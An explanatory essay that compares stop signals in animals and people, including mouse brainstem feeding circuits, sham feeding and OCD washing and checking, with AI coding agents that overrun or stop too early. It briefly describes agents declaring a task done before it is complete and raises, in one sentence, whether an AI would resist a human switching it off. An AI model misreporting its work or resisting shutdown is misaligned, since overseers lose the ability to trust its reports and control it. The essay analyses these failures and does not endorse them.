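# Stopping signals in animals and people, and what they suggest about AI agents that do not stop

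## What an agent needs in order to stop

A stop signal is any internal or external signal that ends an activity under way, such as the feeling of fullness towards the end of a meal or the ring of a kitchen timer. Animals rely on such signals to stop eating or guarding against a danger once they have done enough. Some of these signals appear to fail in people with addiction and in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which may lead a person to wash or check the same thing over and over.

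AI agents have a problem that looks similar. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system trained to produce text) works through a task by taking actions one after another, such as editing a file or running a search. Agents often keep working after they have solved the task, and some continue until an outside limit stops them. Overrun means continuing after the task is done, or after further action is no longer worthwhile. Premature stopping is the opposite error of ending the work, or declaring it done, before the task is complete. The idea that overrun in a program shares more with a compulsion than its outward appearance is a hypothesis, and testing it requires terms that apply equally well to a mouse, a patient and a program.

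### Satiation, set points and drive

Research on eating supplies some of those terms. Gibbons, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Measuring and Interpreting Human Appetite (Satiety/Satiation)*, distinguish satiation, the processes that end a meal and so determine its size, from satiety, the state after a meal that delays the next one. Satiety begins once satiation is complete, and as it fades, hunger returns and drives the animal to seek food again, as Nicze, Dec and colleagues (2024) explain in *Molecular Mechanisms behind Obesity and Their Potential Exploitation*. The distinction has some practical use in understanding obesity. Studies have not shown that people with obesity eat more often than people of healthy weight, but they do take in more calories, which suggests to Gibbons and colleagues that their meals are larger.

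*Gastrointestinal Contributions to the Postprandial Experience* treats hunger and satiety as opposite directions of one sensation, and the distinction between satiation and satiety as more a matter of English usage than of physiology. The distinction is still useful for artificial agents, because an agent can finish a job and still reopen it an hour later.

Signals from the gut are only part of what ends a human meal. Gibbons and colleagues observe that people tend to eat most of what is on their plate, even when they do not particularly like it. They also observe that people learn over thousands of meals how filling different foods are, and can estimate in advance how much they will need. So a stop signal can come from the surroundings or from a learned prediction.

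Hunger is part of a wider process called homeostasis. *Homeostasis* (Billman, 2020) defines it as a self-regulating process by which biological systems stay stable while adjusting to changing external conditions. Much of it works by negative feedback, in which the system detects a departure from a goal and counteracts it. The earliest documented negative feedback device is a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria built in the third century BC. The clock kept time only if the water in its reservoir stayed at a constant level. When the water fell, a float fell with it and opened a valve; when the water rose again, the float rose and shut the valve, much as in a modern toilet cistern.

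A set point is the level that such a system acts to maintain. For human body temperature, it is close to 37 °C. *Conscious experience and emotion* uses the standard term "error signal" for the gap between the actual value and the set point. Drive is the motivation that grows with that gap. Physiologists disagree about how common set points are. Blood glucose and blood calcium are standard examples, but *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes that either has one.

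The idea also has a limit. A float valve never finishes its work, because the water will drop again and the valve will reopen. A fixed bug does not return just because time passes, so an agent that has fixed one needs a signal closer to satiation, but with nothing afterwards that corresponds to returning hunger.

### The agent loop

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents for developers the cycle on which its coding agent runs. Agents from other companies follow much the same one:

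1. The program sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far.
2. The model replies with text, with a request to use one or more tools, or with both.
3. If the reply contains a tool request, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model produces a reply with no tool request. The program returns that reply as the final answer.

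Anthropic's example is a request to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first pass through the loop, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second, it reads the file and the tests. On the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it writes a sentence reporting the fix and requests nothing further, and the run ends.

The loop therefore ends whenever the model replies without a tool request, whether or not the work is any good. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent and adds that the final message may be a question to the user instead of an answer. The basic cycle does not check the files against the request. If the model in the example had asked to read five more files after the tests passed, the program would have fetched them.

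The other way for a run to end is a hard limit on steps, time or money, which the surrounding program enforces whatever the model decides. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits, which developers can omit or misplace. A cap of two passes would have halted the agent in the example above before it edited anything. A run can still exceed a spending cap, because Anthropic's program compares the total with the cap only after each response arrives. It can overshoot by the price of that response, and by more if helper agents are still working. Without limits, the loop runs until the model finishes by itself. Anthropic considers that fine for well-defined tasks but warns that open-ended requests, such as one to improve a codebase, can run long.

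A hard bound carries no information about the task, so it can stop one agent a step before it succeeds and let another waste forty steps after succeeding.

### Learning from reward

Part of an agent's behaviour may come from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The learner takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and compares it with the reward it expected. The action becomes more likely in similar circumstances if the reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. Over many trials the learner approaches the pattern of action that brings the largest total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less than early ones. Neuroscientists use the same theory to explain how animals learn. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out that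 the theory doesn't explain where the reward comes from. Older feedback models of hunger and thirst explain what the body lacks, but not how an animal learns a complicated way of getting it. Keramati and Gutkin combine the two by defining reward as the reduction of drive.

Without some such addition, an instruction to maximise reward doesn't specify how much is enough. A learner can still acquire the habit of stopping if stopping earns it more reward. If every step carries a small penalty, idle steps after success lower the total, and training tends to remove them. But if the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a hundred harmless steps after the solution leave the reward unchanged, and training does little to remove them.

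### Sensor, criterion and link

Stopping an activity because it has achieved enough requires three parts: a sensor that registers what has been achieved so far, a criterion for how much is enough, and a link to behaviour that ends the activity when the criterion is met. This division is adapted from control engineering. *Homeostatic medicine* divides a feedback system into the controlled variable, a sensor, a comparator that compares the sensor's reading with a specified value, and effectors that change the variable.

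Each part can fail while the others work, as in the water clock. If the float leaks, it sits too low, and the valve stays open after the reservoir is full. If the arm is badly bent, a sound float shuts the valve only at a water level above the rim. If grit is stuck in the valve, water keeps flowing even though the float has risen correctly. The reservoir overflows in all three cases, but replacing the float fixes only the first.

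A coding agent can go wrong in the same three places. If its tests never exercise the bug, it has no sensor for the bug. If the request is to improve a codebase, it may have excellent tests but no criterion for stopping, because any codebase can be better. And if the model writes that all the tests pass and the task is complete, then requests another tool anyway, it lacks the link between judging the task complete and stopping. An observer who sees only that the agent ran too long cannot tell which of these failed. Similarly, an agent that stops too early may have a test that passes too easily or a standard that is too low, and the early stop alone doesn't show which.

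Real bodies are more complicated than the scheme. *Homeostatic medicine* cautions that biological regulation has many layered and nested feedback paths. A failure in one path may not show while another compensates for it.

Two other things are called stop signals. The first is the tone in psychologists' stop-signal task. Participants press a key whenever a cue appears, but on some trials a tone follows the cue and they must hold back. The task measures how people cancel a single movement within a fraction of a second, and it doesn't test whether they can judge that they have done enough. The second is a human switching a system off, in which case the person decides when it should stop. Strands Agents, a software toolkit for building agents, lists outside cancellation as a separate stop reason from the model finishing its response or reaching a limit. Whether an AI system would accept or resist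 such an interruption is a different problem from whether it can recognise a finished task.

### When stopping is right

Calling a run too long requires some idea of how long it should be. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* explains diminishing returns with the example of reading a journal article. A glance at the figures gives the gist, the main text adds nuance, and by the end of the supplementary material each further minute yields very little. The general rule is to continue only while the expected gain from the next step outweighs the time and resources it uses.

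For animals, the classic version is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. A forager depleting a patch of food should leave when its intake rate there falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. If intake starts at $r_0$ and decays exponentially at rate $g$, and the environment's average is $\rho$, the best leaving time is $t^* = \ln(r_0/\rho)/g$. With a starting rate of 45 units and a decay of 0.075 per second, a forager should leave after about 10.8 seconds if the environment's average is 20, and after about 7.8 seconds if it is 25. The patch is the same in both cases, but leaving is worth more in the second. An agent with one task and no penalty for extra steps has no such alternative to weigh against continuing.

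Grima, Haberkern and colleagues (2025) report in *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience* that the theorem fits the behaviour of many species and some human hunter-gatherers. They stress that it describes an ideal solution in a simplified world and does not explain the mechanism that makes an animal leave. In *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026) reanalysed three experiments in which 68 people and eight rats foraged in patches that ran down at a known rate. Leaving times varied even when the circumstances were identical, and the variation could be accounted for by a model in which the forager chooses at random at each moment whether to leave, with odds that depend on the current reward. One late departure is therefore weak evidence that a forager's stopping mechanism is faulty, and a consistent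 tendency to leave late is better evidence.

In AI the corresponding idea is the value of computation, from work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives the one-step form:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t] - \kappa$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's state after $t$ units of thinking, $V$ is the value of that state, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for one more unit. The agent should keep thinking while the expression is positive. The expectation is taken before the result is known, so a step can be worth taking and still turn up nothing. The penalty can include lateness, as in *Late but Valuable* (2026), where a model must accept, reject or continue work on a laboratory sample under deadlines of 2.1 to 60 seconds.

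Looking only one step ahead can mislead an agent when the next step is useless by itself but makes a better one possible. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) instead compares the value of stopping now with the value of continuing and deciding well at every later round. In its experiments, three commercial language models wrote code for 50 programming tasks and revised it for ten rounds, while an automatic test suite scored each version for correctness, speed and memory use. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, but cost rose almost linearly, by between a quarter of a cent and one cent a round. When returns shrink as the score rises, the best policy is to stop once the score reaches a fixed threshold, whatever the round. On 50 new problems, that policy did better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. The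 conditions were favourable, because the test suite provided a score for each version and the procedure always kept the best version so far, so an extra round could waste money but could not make the code worse.

Extra work can often spoil a result. This example uses invented numbers to show how much that matters. An agent has a result that is 90% likely to be correct. A correct result is worth 30 points, and each check subtracts 1 point. If there is an error, the check finds it half the time and the agent repairs it. If the result is correct, there is a 1% chance that the check raises a false alarm and the agent breaks it.

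The first check gains 0.10 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5 from repairing errors and loses 0.90 × 0.01 × 30 = 0.27 from breaking correct work. Running it takes another 1, which leaves a net gain of 0.23, so the check is worthwhile. If it finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to about 5.3%, and a second check would have a net gain of about −0.5, so the agent should stop. If it raises an alarm, a second check is worthwhile, because some alarms are false and a freshly "repaired" result has about a 15% chance of being wrong.

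The break-even point in this example is an error probability of about 8.5%. Higher stakes lower it and justify more checking. If a correct result is worth 300 instead of 30, and each check finds no error, the first three checks are worth doing and a fourth is not. However valuable the result, the break-even point never falls below about 2%, because below that level a check is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. Some checking is therefore rational, and an agent that checks important work twice is not in overrun merely because the work was already right.

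The stopping rule depends on the agent's estimate of its own error. An agent that assumes a 30% chance of error when the true figure is 10% will make three clean checks before it stops, when one would be enough. If its estimate doesn't fall after a clean check, it will keep checking indefinitely, even though it applies the rule correctly each time.

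## How a mouse ends a meal

A mouse that has fasted overnight eats in short bursts and stops with most of the meal still undigested. *Neural and hormonal mechanisms of appetite regulation during eating* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human stomach takes four to six hours to empty after a balanced meal. An animal that kept eating until digestion had replaced what its body had used would eat far too much. It has to stop in response to earlier signals, which come first from the mouth, then from the stomach and intestine, and over a much longer period from body fat.

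### From the mouth to the brainstem

Before a mouse takes its first bite, the sight and smell of food make its AgRP neurons, which promote eating, less active and its POMC neurons, which suppress it, more active. The two groups are neighbours in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. The body also starts to release saliva, digestive enzymes and insulin. Both groups of neurons respond quickly to food, but Sun and colleagues write that neither directly starts or ends a meal.

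Food in the mouth then stimulates receptors for taste and touch, and swallowing stretches the throat and oesophagus. Several cranial nerves probably carry these signals to the brainstem. *Effects of Oro-Sensory Exposure on Satiation and Underlying Neurophysiological Mechanisms* treats that route as a hypothesis in people, partly because the clusters of brainstem cells involved are too small to study easily.

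The stomach relaxes as food arrives, so the pressure inside it dips at the start of a meal. As the stomach fills, the pressure rises and stretch receptors in its wall respond. In mice, this stretch does more to end a meal than the nutrients in the gut do. Some half-digested food enters the small intestine while the animal is still eating, and cells in the intestinal lining release hormones in response. One is cholecystokinin (CCK), which *No Guts, No Loss* describes as a response to meals rich in fat and protein. Another is glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1), which some neurons in the brainstem also make. Ghrelin, a stomach hormone that stimulates appetite, rises during fasting and falls during a meal.

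Much of this information travels up the vagus nerve, which links the gut to the brain. Its sensory fibres end in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a cluster of cells low in the brainstem. In mice, stimulating stretch-sensing fibres from the stomach wall suppressed AgRP neurons strongly but briefly, while stimulating fibres from the intestinal wall suppressed them for longer.

The evidence Sun and colleagues review suggests that the hormone CCK works through the stomach fibres, since silencing them weakened its effect on eating. The fibres also carry receptors for GLP-1, but liraglutide, a drug that mimics GLP-1, reduced appetite just as much when they were silenced. Drugs of this class, which doctors prescribe for obesity and diabetes and researchers have also tested against heavy drinking, must therefore have some other route to the brain.

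Leptin works on the slowest time scale. Fat tissue makes this hormone, which *Neural Circuits* describes as inhibiting hunger and so helping to balance the body's energy. Its level depends largely on how much fat the body has stored, so one meal changes it little. Leptin can still affect a single meal, because vagal neurons with receptors for CCK also have receptors for leptin.

Physiologists have thought for decades that the brainstem ends a meal. An abstract on World Wide traces the idea to classic experiments on decerebrate rats, whose brainstems had been surgically disconnected from the higher brain. In the standard account, signals from the gut build up during the meal, and the solitary tract nucleus acts like a fuel gauge. Until recently, nobody had tested this by recording from cells in the nucleus of an awake, eating animal.

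### A fast brake and a slow one

Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, made such recordings from two kinds of cell in this nucleus that suppress eating without making the animal feel ill. A mouse has about 600 PRLH neurons, which make prolactin-releasing hormone, and about 290 GCG neurons, which make GLP-1. The team gave the cells a protein that glows when they are active and measured the glow through an optical fibre.

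When the researchers pumped a liquid diet straight into the stomach, the activity of the PRLH neurons began to rise after three and a half minutes, grew with the amount infused and stayed high for the rest of the session. When mice drank the same diet, activity rose within seconds of the first lick, fell soon after the licking stopped and did not track the total amount drunk.

Taste produced much of the fast response. Sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, triggered the response when mice drank it but not when it went directly into the stomach. In mice bred with a greatly reduced sense of taste, the response to glucose was about a sixth of its normal size. Water had little effect.

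To find out what the fast signal does, the team made the PRLH neurons sensitive to light and switched a laser on whenever the mouse licked. The average bout of licking shrank from 111 licks to 23, but the number of bouts stayed the same. Switching the laser on only between bouts had no effect, even though the neurons then received ten times as many pulses. Silencing the neurons during licking made bouts longer.

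In a further test, mice chose between two bottles of the same liquid, and the researchers stimulated the neurons whenever a mouse drank from the bottle it preferred. That bottle's share of the licks fell from 80% to 2%, but total intake did not change, because the mice drank from the other bottle instead. PRLH activity apparently makes the current mouthful less attractive. It slows eating, which may protect the animal from the discomfort of eating too fast, but it does not make the animal full.

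GCG neurons tracked meal size much better. Their activity took over two minutes to reach half its peak, and its level after the food was gone closely matched how much the mouse had eaten. Sucralose did not activate them, and they responded normally to glucose in mice with little sense of taste. Air pumped into the stomach and an unabsorbed sugar that swells the intestine both activated them, so stretch seems to be their main input. But another set of recordings in mice suggests that these neurons respond to nutrients in the intestine, through a route that bypasses the vagus nerve.

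GCG neurons also reduce eating after stimulation ends. Ly and colleagues stimulated them for an hour with no food present, then turned the laser off and offered the liquid diet. The mice drank 0.8 ml instead of 2.5 ml. They started fewer bouts, but each bout was as long as usual, and longer stimulation beforehand reduced intake further. Stimulating PRLH neurons in the same way had no effect. So PRLH neurons shorten the current bout of eating, while GCG neurons make a new bout less likely for tens of minutes, an effect closer to satiety than to satiation.

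### Most of the region follows the mouth

Two rare types of cell might not represent their neighbours, so Ly, Yi and colleagues recorded single cells across the nucleus's main excitatory population, which includes all the cell types there that are known to reduce eating (*Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, 2025 preprint, revised February 2026). They fixed the mice's heads and restrained their lower bodies to keep the image steady enough to follow individual cells.

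Infusing a moderate meal into the stomach over ten minutes activated 53% of the cells, and activity rose as the gauge account predicts. When the mouse ate by mouth, the median cell responded after 4.7 seconds, compared with 66 seconds for the infusion. Of the cells that eating activated, 70% were active only while the mouse had access to the food, 25% stayed active afterwards, and 5% became active only afterwards. The response closely followed the total amount of food during infusion but not during eating.

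This is odd, because swallowed food also reaches the stomach. The team checked whether the food moved through the gut differently, and found no difference in how much fat remained in the stomach or entered the blood. When they compared the same cells under both conditions, 42% of those that responded at all responded only to the infusion, so many cells could evidently respond to the gut but did not during a normal meal. This may be because local inhibitory neurons reduce the input from the gut when food comes by mouth.

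The researchers then blocked parts of the gut's input. When they cut the vagus nerve on the side they were recording from, the share of cells responding to an injection of CCK fell from 78% to 40%, but the share responding to a drink of liquid diet barely changed, from 62% to 55%. A drug that blocks the CCK receptor did not change the response to fat the mice drank or how much of it they drank. It did greatly weaken the response to fat infused into the stomach, and mice given the drug ate more afterwards.

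Some of the fast input comes from the paraventricular hypothalamus, a region higher in the brain. When the researchers silenced its connections to the nucleus, mice ate 0.31 g of chow instead of 0.17 g, while their water intake stayed the same. The fast signals from this region therefore help limit how much a mouse eats.

Ly and colleagues interpret this activity as anticipation. Digestion takes hours, so a signal from the mouth is useful if it predicts how the food will later affect the body. Some cells responded earlier, to a sound that the mice had learned to associate with food.

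But a response that rises and falls with each burst of licking cannot by itself record how much the mouse has eaten. Either something adds up the bursts, or the minority of slower cells supplies the total. The GCG neurons of the earlier study still act as a gauge, because they responded the same way whether food came by mouth or by infusion. Fat put directly into the stomach also satisfied the mice more than the same amount drunk, so the slow pathway can restrain eating. The newer recordings mainly show that most cells in the region do not follow that pathway during a meal.

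### A delay between the bite and the stop

Neurons elsewhere in the brainstem may do some of the adding up. In 2025 Srikanta Chowdhury, Alexander Nectow and colleagues at Columbia University reported in the journal *Cell* that they had found a new group of neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the midbrain. These neurons make CCK, which the intestine also releases as a hormone.

*Deep mining in the dorsal raphe* (Röhrdanz, Wulff and Balueva, 2025) describes the main experiments. The researchers gave hungry mice food one pellet at a time and recorded the neurons' activity. It rose each time a mouse took a pellet and returned to its starting level within 20 to 30 seconds. Smelling food was enough to raise it, and Tran's *Brainstem Neurons Integrate Multisensory Signals to Decide When Mealtime is Over* reports that seeing pellets behind a barrier was too. Ghrelin silenced the neurons, whereas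 CCK, GLP-1 and other hormones associated with fullness activated them. Filling the stomach raised their activity slowly. Pain and fear, which can also stop an animal eating, had no effect.

Activating the neurons with light made meals smaller by lengthening the gaps between pellets. The mice began meals as often as before. Stronger activation made them stop sooner, according to Columbia University's *These Neurons Send Order to Stop Eating*, but they still slowed down gradually.

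In another experiment, the researchers activated the neurons just before food became available. Eating decreased within minutes, and the effect lasted about half an hour, far longer than the burst of activity after a bite. Nectow told Tran that the neurons work like "a really dumb counter that can count to one and then reset". Neurons that respond to single bites could still end a meal if each bite left a weak effect that faded slowly, because the effects of successive bites would add up until the animal stopped eating.

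Nobody yet knows where the lasting effect occurs. These neurons seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, which can act at a distance from the neuron that releases them, rather than through the fast transmitters that most neurons use. That would be consistent with a slow effect, but it doesn't explain the delay.

The experiments show that the neurons receive many kinds of information about food and that activating them shortens a meal. This is more modest than Columbia University's account, in which the neurons make the final decision to stop. An outside neuroscientist, Scott Sternson of the University of California, San Diego, told Tran that the work adds another part to the list. In terms of sensor, criterion and link, the list now includes several sensors and several ways of slowing an animal down, but not yet a place where the brain compares a running total with a standard for enough.

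### Full or sick

An animal can also stop eating because it feels ill, so a researcher who measures only how much it ate may mistake sickness for fullness. This possibility is central to a dispute about CGRP neurons, which make calcitonin gene-related peptide and sit in the parabrachial nucleus, a relay above the solitary tract nucleus.

These neurons respond to many things that cause nausea, and stimulating them stops an animal from eating and is unpleasant for it. Earlier work also linked them to ordinary meals. One group found that their activity rose over about an hour of feeding. Another silenced them permanently with tetanus toxin, and hungry mice then ate larger meals. Based on such evidence, reviews such as *Obesity* describe them as a short-term brake on food intake.

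Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, looked again at single CGRP neurons. About 23% responded while mice drank a liquid diet, but the response followed the licking and did not build up. In a test with repeated short periods of access, the response climbed gradually in only one of 122 cells. A moderate meal infused into the stomach activated 10% of the cells, which was not statistically different from the 6% activated by salt water. Concentrated fat activated 36%, but mice later avoided a flavour paired with the infusion, so it had probably made them feel unwell. Lithium chloride, which causes nausea, activated 43%, and hardly any of these cells had responded to drinking.

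The team then silenced the CGRP neurons with light while mice drank. This did not change how much hungry or well-fed mice consumed, how long their bouts lasted or how large their meals were. The silencing itself appears to have worked, because it made the same mice drink more of a bitter quinine solution, as previous studies had found. It also affected learning. Mice normally come to avoid a sweet drink if they feel sick after it, but they failed to learn this when the researchers silenced the neurons only during the drinking, before the sickness began.

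Jarvie and colleagues say they cannot explain the conflict with the toxin experiment. They suggest that other circuits may adapt when the neurons are permanently lost, and that the neurons might matter under conditions they did not test. Their feeding tests used a liquid diet and lasted one or two hours. Still, switching the neurons off for the length of a meal tests their role in that meal more directly than destroying them does. On present evidence, the neurons contribute mainly to sickness and to learning which foods cause it, and a mouse can end an ordinary meal without them.

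### When the food never arrives

Sham feeding, a much older method, removes the gut's contribution. The animal tastes, chews and swallows normally, but the food drains out through a tube before the body can digest it. Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls (1981), in *Satiety Role of the Small Intestine Examined in Sham-Feeding Rhesus Monkeys*, fitted four monkeys with one tube in the stomach and another at the start of the small intestine.

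With both tubes closed, hungry monkeys took 85% of their food in the first ten minutes of a 40-minute test. Then they groomed, looked around and seemed to fall asleep. With the stomach tube open, they started at the same speed but kept feeding. They rarely paused for more than a minute, and the researchers described them as "locked" to the food spout. They consumed 2.9 times their normal amount.

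Opening only the tube in the intestine helped to separate the effects of the stomach and the intestine. About a third of the food stayed in the stomach, but the monkeys' intake and behaviour still changed strikingly. Food normally reaches the intestine before a meal ends, and X-rays of two monkeys showed a large amount there when they stopped eating. Gibbs and colleagues concluded that a normal-sized meal requires food to collect in the small intestine, and that signals from the mouth and throat are not enough.

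CCK was a strong candidate for the intestinal signal. In *Gibbs and Smith and CCK Satiation*, Smith and Gibbs (2014) recall that sham-feeding rats, after 17 hours without food, did not stop once in a two-hour test. Infusing food into the small intestine or injecting CCK stopped them, though their stomachs stayed empty, and in both cases they behaved like satisfied animals. It is unlikely that they had merely felt sick, because CCK did not reduce how much water they drank and, at doses that reduced eating, did not teach them to avoid a flavour.

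Experience may explain part of the apparent conflict between sham feeding and the recordings in which the mouth dominates. According to Davis, Smith and colleagues (1999), in *Increase in intake with sham feeding experience is concentration dependent*, most studies find that animals need about three sham meals to reach their maximum intake, although one study with a dilute solution found the maximum at the first. Intake would rise this way if taste restrains eating partly because the animal has learned what usually follows it. The learned prediction would still restrain the animal at the first sham meal, then weaken after several meals without the usual consequences. The monkey experiments show that a prediction from the mouth cannot replace food in the gut, but the mouse recordings show that the brain still uses such predictions extensively.

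The findings from the two lines of work still conflict on CCK. *Neuropeptides at the crossroad of fear and hunger* reports that drugs that block its receptor increase meal size in some studies, but in the newer recordings they made no difference to mice drinking fat. CCK can stop a meal when almost every other signal from the gut is missing, but stopping may not depend on it when all the signals are intact.

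### Losing the slow signal

A very few people inherit two faulty copies of the gene for leptin, the long-term signal, and make no working hormone. They are intensely hungry from early childhood, seek food again soon after eating and become severely obese, although their mouths, stomachs and vagus nerves can still respond to a meal. Daily injections of leptin largely restore control of their appetite and substantially reduce their weight.

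The case also shows that the signals that arise during a meal depend on leptin levels, which the meal itself hardly changes. Without leptin, the brain gets no signal that the body has stored fat, however much there is, and responds as if the body were starving, even when the stomach is full.

Most people with ordinary obesity, by contrast, have plenty of leptin, and giving them more has had disappointing results. Researchers call this leptin resistance. In rats, part of the problem may lie in the vagus nerve. *Leptin Resistance in Vagal Afferent Neurons Inhibits Cholecystokinin Signaling and Satiation* used rats that had become obese on a rich diet and did not respond to a low dose of CCK. It also tested a dose ten times higher, to find out whether the rats' response was weakened or they could not respond at all.

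### Redundancy and override

When one part of this system changes, other parts often compensate. *Neuropeptides at the crossroad of fear and hunger* reports that repeated injections of CCK make meals smaller but more frequent in rats and people. Silencing PRLH neurons lengthens bursts of licking but has little effect on the total.

The redundancy is only partial. Sun and colleagues report that silencing another group of cells in the solitary tract nucleus, those with receptors for the hormone calcitonin, makes mice steadily overeat and gain weight. In *Intact vagal gut‐brain signalling prevents hyperphagia and excessive weight gain*, rats that had lost the vagal neurons that respond to CCK also overate and gained excess weight on a diet high in fat and sugar.

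Other motives can also outweigh the signals. In extreme hunger, AgRP neurons suppress responses to pain, so an animal keeps looking for food despite an injury that would otherwise stop it. Conversely, nausea from a poison in the blood can end a meal however hungry the animal is.

Learned cues can restart eating in an animal that has recently had enough. Reppucci and Petrovich (2012) trained rats to associate a tone with food pellets, then played the tone when the rats had either fasted or eaten their fill. Untrained rats ate more when hungry than when full, while trained rats ate similarly large amounts in both conditions. Among full rats, the trained group clearly ate more in the first two tests, but the difference was gone by the third and fourth because the untrained rats were also eating large amounts. The untrained rats had never learned to connect the tone with food, so perhaps the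 test itself had become a cue for them.

Nothing suggests that the trained rats had faulty stomachs, hormones or nerves. Their signals of fullness presumably arrived as usual but did not stop them from eating. Overeating alone therefore does not show that a signal is faulty, and neither does compulsive washing, which some researchers attribute to the failure of a "satiety-like" signal.

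## Washing and checking that bring no sense of completion

The two main symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder are obsessions and compulsions. Obsessions are unwanted thoughts, urges or images that keep returning, such as the thought that one's hands carry germs. Compulsions are acts or mental routines that a person feels driven to repeat, often in response to an obsession. Many compulsions are ordinary precautions, like washing or checking a lock, and patients usually recognise that they take them much too far.

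The psychologist Graham Reed collected patients' descriptions of their compulsions. Very few told him that something forced them to act, and most said they couldn't stop, as Woody, Lewis and colleagues (2005) recount in *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing*. One patient said, "I can't convince myself that I've finished what I'm doing".

### Why a precaution has no natural end

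Szechtman and Woody (2004), in *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder as a Disturbance of Security Motivation*, built a theory around the inability to feel that washing or checking is complete. They proposed that people and other animals have a security motivation system, a set of brain circuits that deals with possible danger rather than danger already present. A weak or ambiguous cue is enough to activate it. The animal becomes wary and takes precautions, such as looking around, checking or washing. Without precautions, the wariness fades only slowly.

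When an animal eats, its brain can detect the food in its mouth and stomach. A successful precaution gives the brain nothing similar to detect, and in *A biological security motivation system for potential threats*, Woody and Szechtman (2013) call this success a non-event. An animal that looks for a predator and sees none has learned little, because predators hide. Nobody can see whether a door handle is free of germs, whereas a coding agent can at least run a test for the bug it has just fixed.

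Szechtman and Woody argue that since nothing outside the body can signal safety, the signal must come from taking the precaution. Washing or checking normally produces a feeling of knowing that one has done enough, and this feeling ends the motive. They named this feeling yedasentience, from the Hebrew for knowing and the Latin for feeling. They compare it to satiety, although it is closer to satiation because it ends an activity already under way. They suggest that in OCD the feeling either does not arise or is too weak to end the motive.

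Some of the support comes from people without the disorder. In earlier experiments by the same group, volunteers who put a hand in a bin of dirty diapers stayed wary until they washed. Clear information that there was no real threat did little to calm them.

The theory also has to explain why compulsive episodes ever end. In *Motivation, Time Course, and Heterogeneity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Woody and Szechtman (2005) reply that the wariness eventually fades on its own. Most people can cut it short by taking a precaution, but people with OCD have largely lost that ability.

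### A thirty-second wash

Endless washing could come from a problem of starting, in which a person reacts too strongly to a hint of danger, or a problem of stopping, in which the reaction is normal but falls too little after washing. Hinds, Woody and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the two in *When Too Much Is Not Enough* by testing 70 patients and 72 people with no known mental disorder.

The main experiment compared 57 controls with 57 patients whose main compulsion was washing. Each participant sat beside a sink and rested for two minutes, then spent two minutes moving one hand through a bin of wet diapers, dry diapers or Styrofoam beads. The dry diapers were clean, and the researchers had wetted the others themselves, but both kinds lay in a hospital wastebin labelled "Pediatrics". Participants then had 30 seconds to wash, and later they could wash for as long as they liked. After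 each stage they sat still with their eyes closed while the researchers recorded their heartbeat.

The heart normally speeds up slightly with each breath in and slows with each breath out. This variation reflects how strongly the vagus nerve is slowing the heart. When a person becomes wary, the nerve slows the heart less and the heartbeat becomes more regular. Hinds and colleagues therefore used the drop in variation from its resting level to measure how strongly the threat had activated security motivation. Because this is an indirect measure, they also asked participants how contaminated they felt and how satisfied they were with each wash.

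Diapers caused much more activation than beads, and at this point patients and controls did not differ significantly. After the 30-second wash, activation from the diapers fell significantly less in the patients. Their feelings of contamination also fell less. During the free wash, the patients washed for much longer than the controls. Afterwards, the physiological difference between the groups was smaller and no longer significant, but the patients were still less satisfied.

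Each of the three kinds of bin was tested on only about 19 patients, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the initial reaction. Any such difference was probably smaller than the one after the wash, which the experiment detected with the same number of people.

Hinds and colleagues suggest that the stop signal has a quick part and a lasting part, as it does for eating. Satisfaction may have stayed low because extra washing supplied only the quick part, much as a stomach full of water suppresses hunger briefly. That would also leave patients easy to set off again. The researchers proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it. Patients might also have given low ratings because washing for so long was unpleasant.

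A second experiment used only wet diapers and compared 13 patients whose main compulsion was checking with 15 controls. Activation rose and fell almost identically in the two groups, and they did not differ significantly in washing time or satisfaction. The groups were small, but the result suggests that OCD does not weaken every stop signal, since washing worked normally for patients whose main problem was checking.

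### Checking with the answers in hand

If the fault is specific to one kind of precaution, checking should calm washers but not checkers. *In the Wake of a Possible Mistake* (Hinds, Woody and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a pill-sorting task. Participants sorted pills of three colours into a weekly pillbox, supposedly to try out a new system for preventing medication errors. The experimenter later told them that the system was for cancer patients, that earlier participants had often made mistakes without realising, and that such mistakes could be fatal. Participants then had 90 seconds to check their work against a correctly filled pillbox.

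The researchers first tried the task on 88 people without OCD. Those who sorted pills and were warned of danger became activated, but those who sorted sweets with no mention of danger did not. Pill sorters who then spent 90 seconds checking returned almost to their resting level, while those who had to sit still for that time remained activated.

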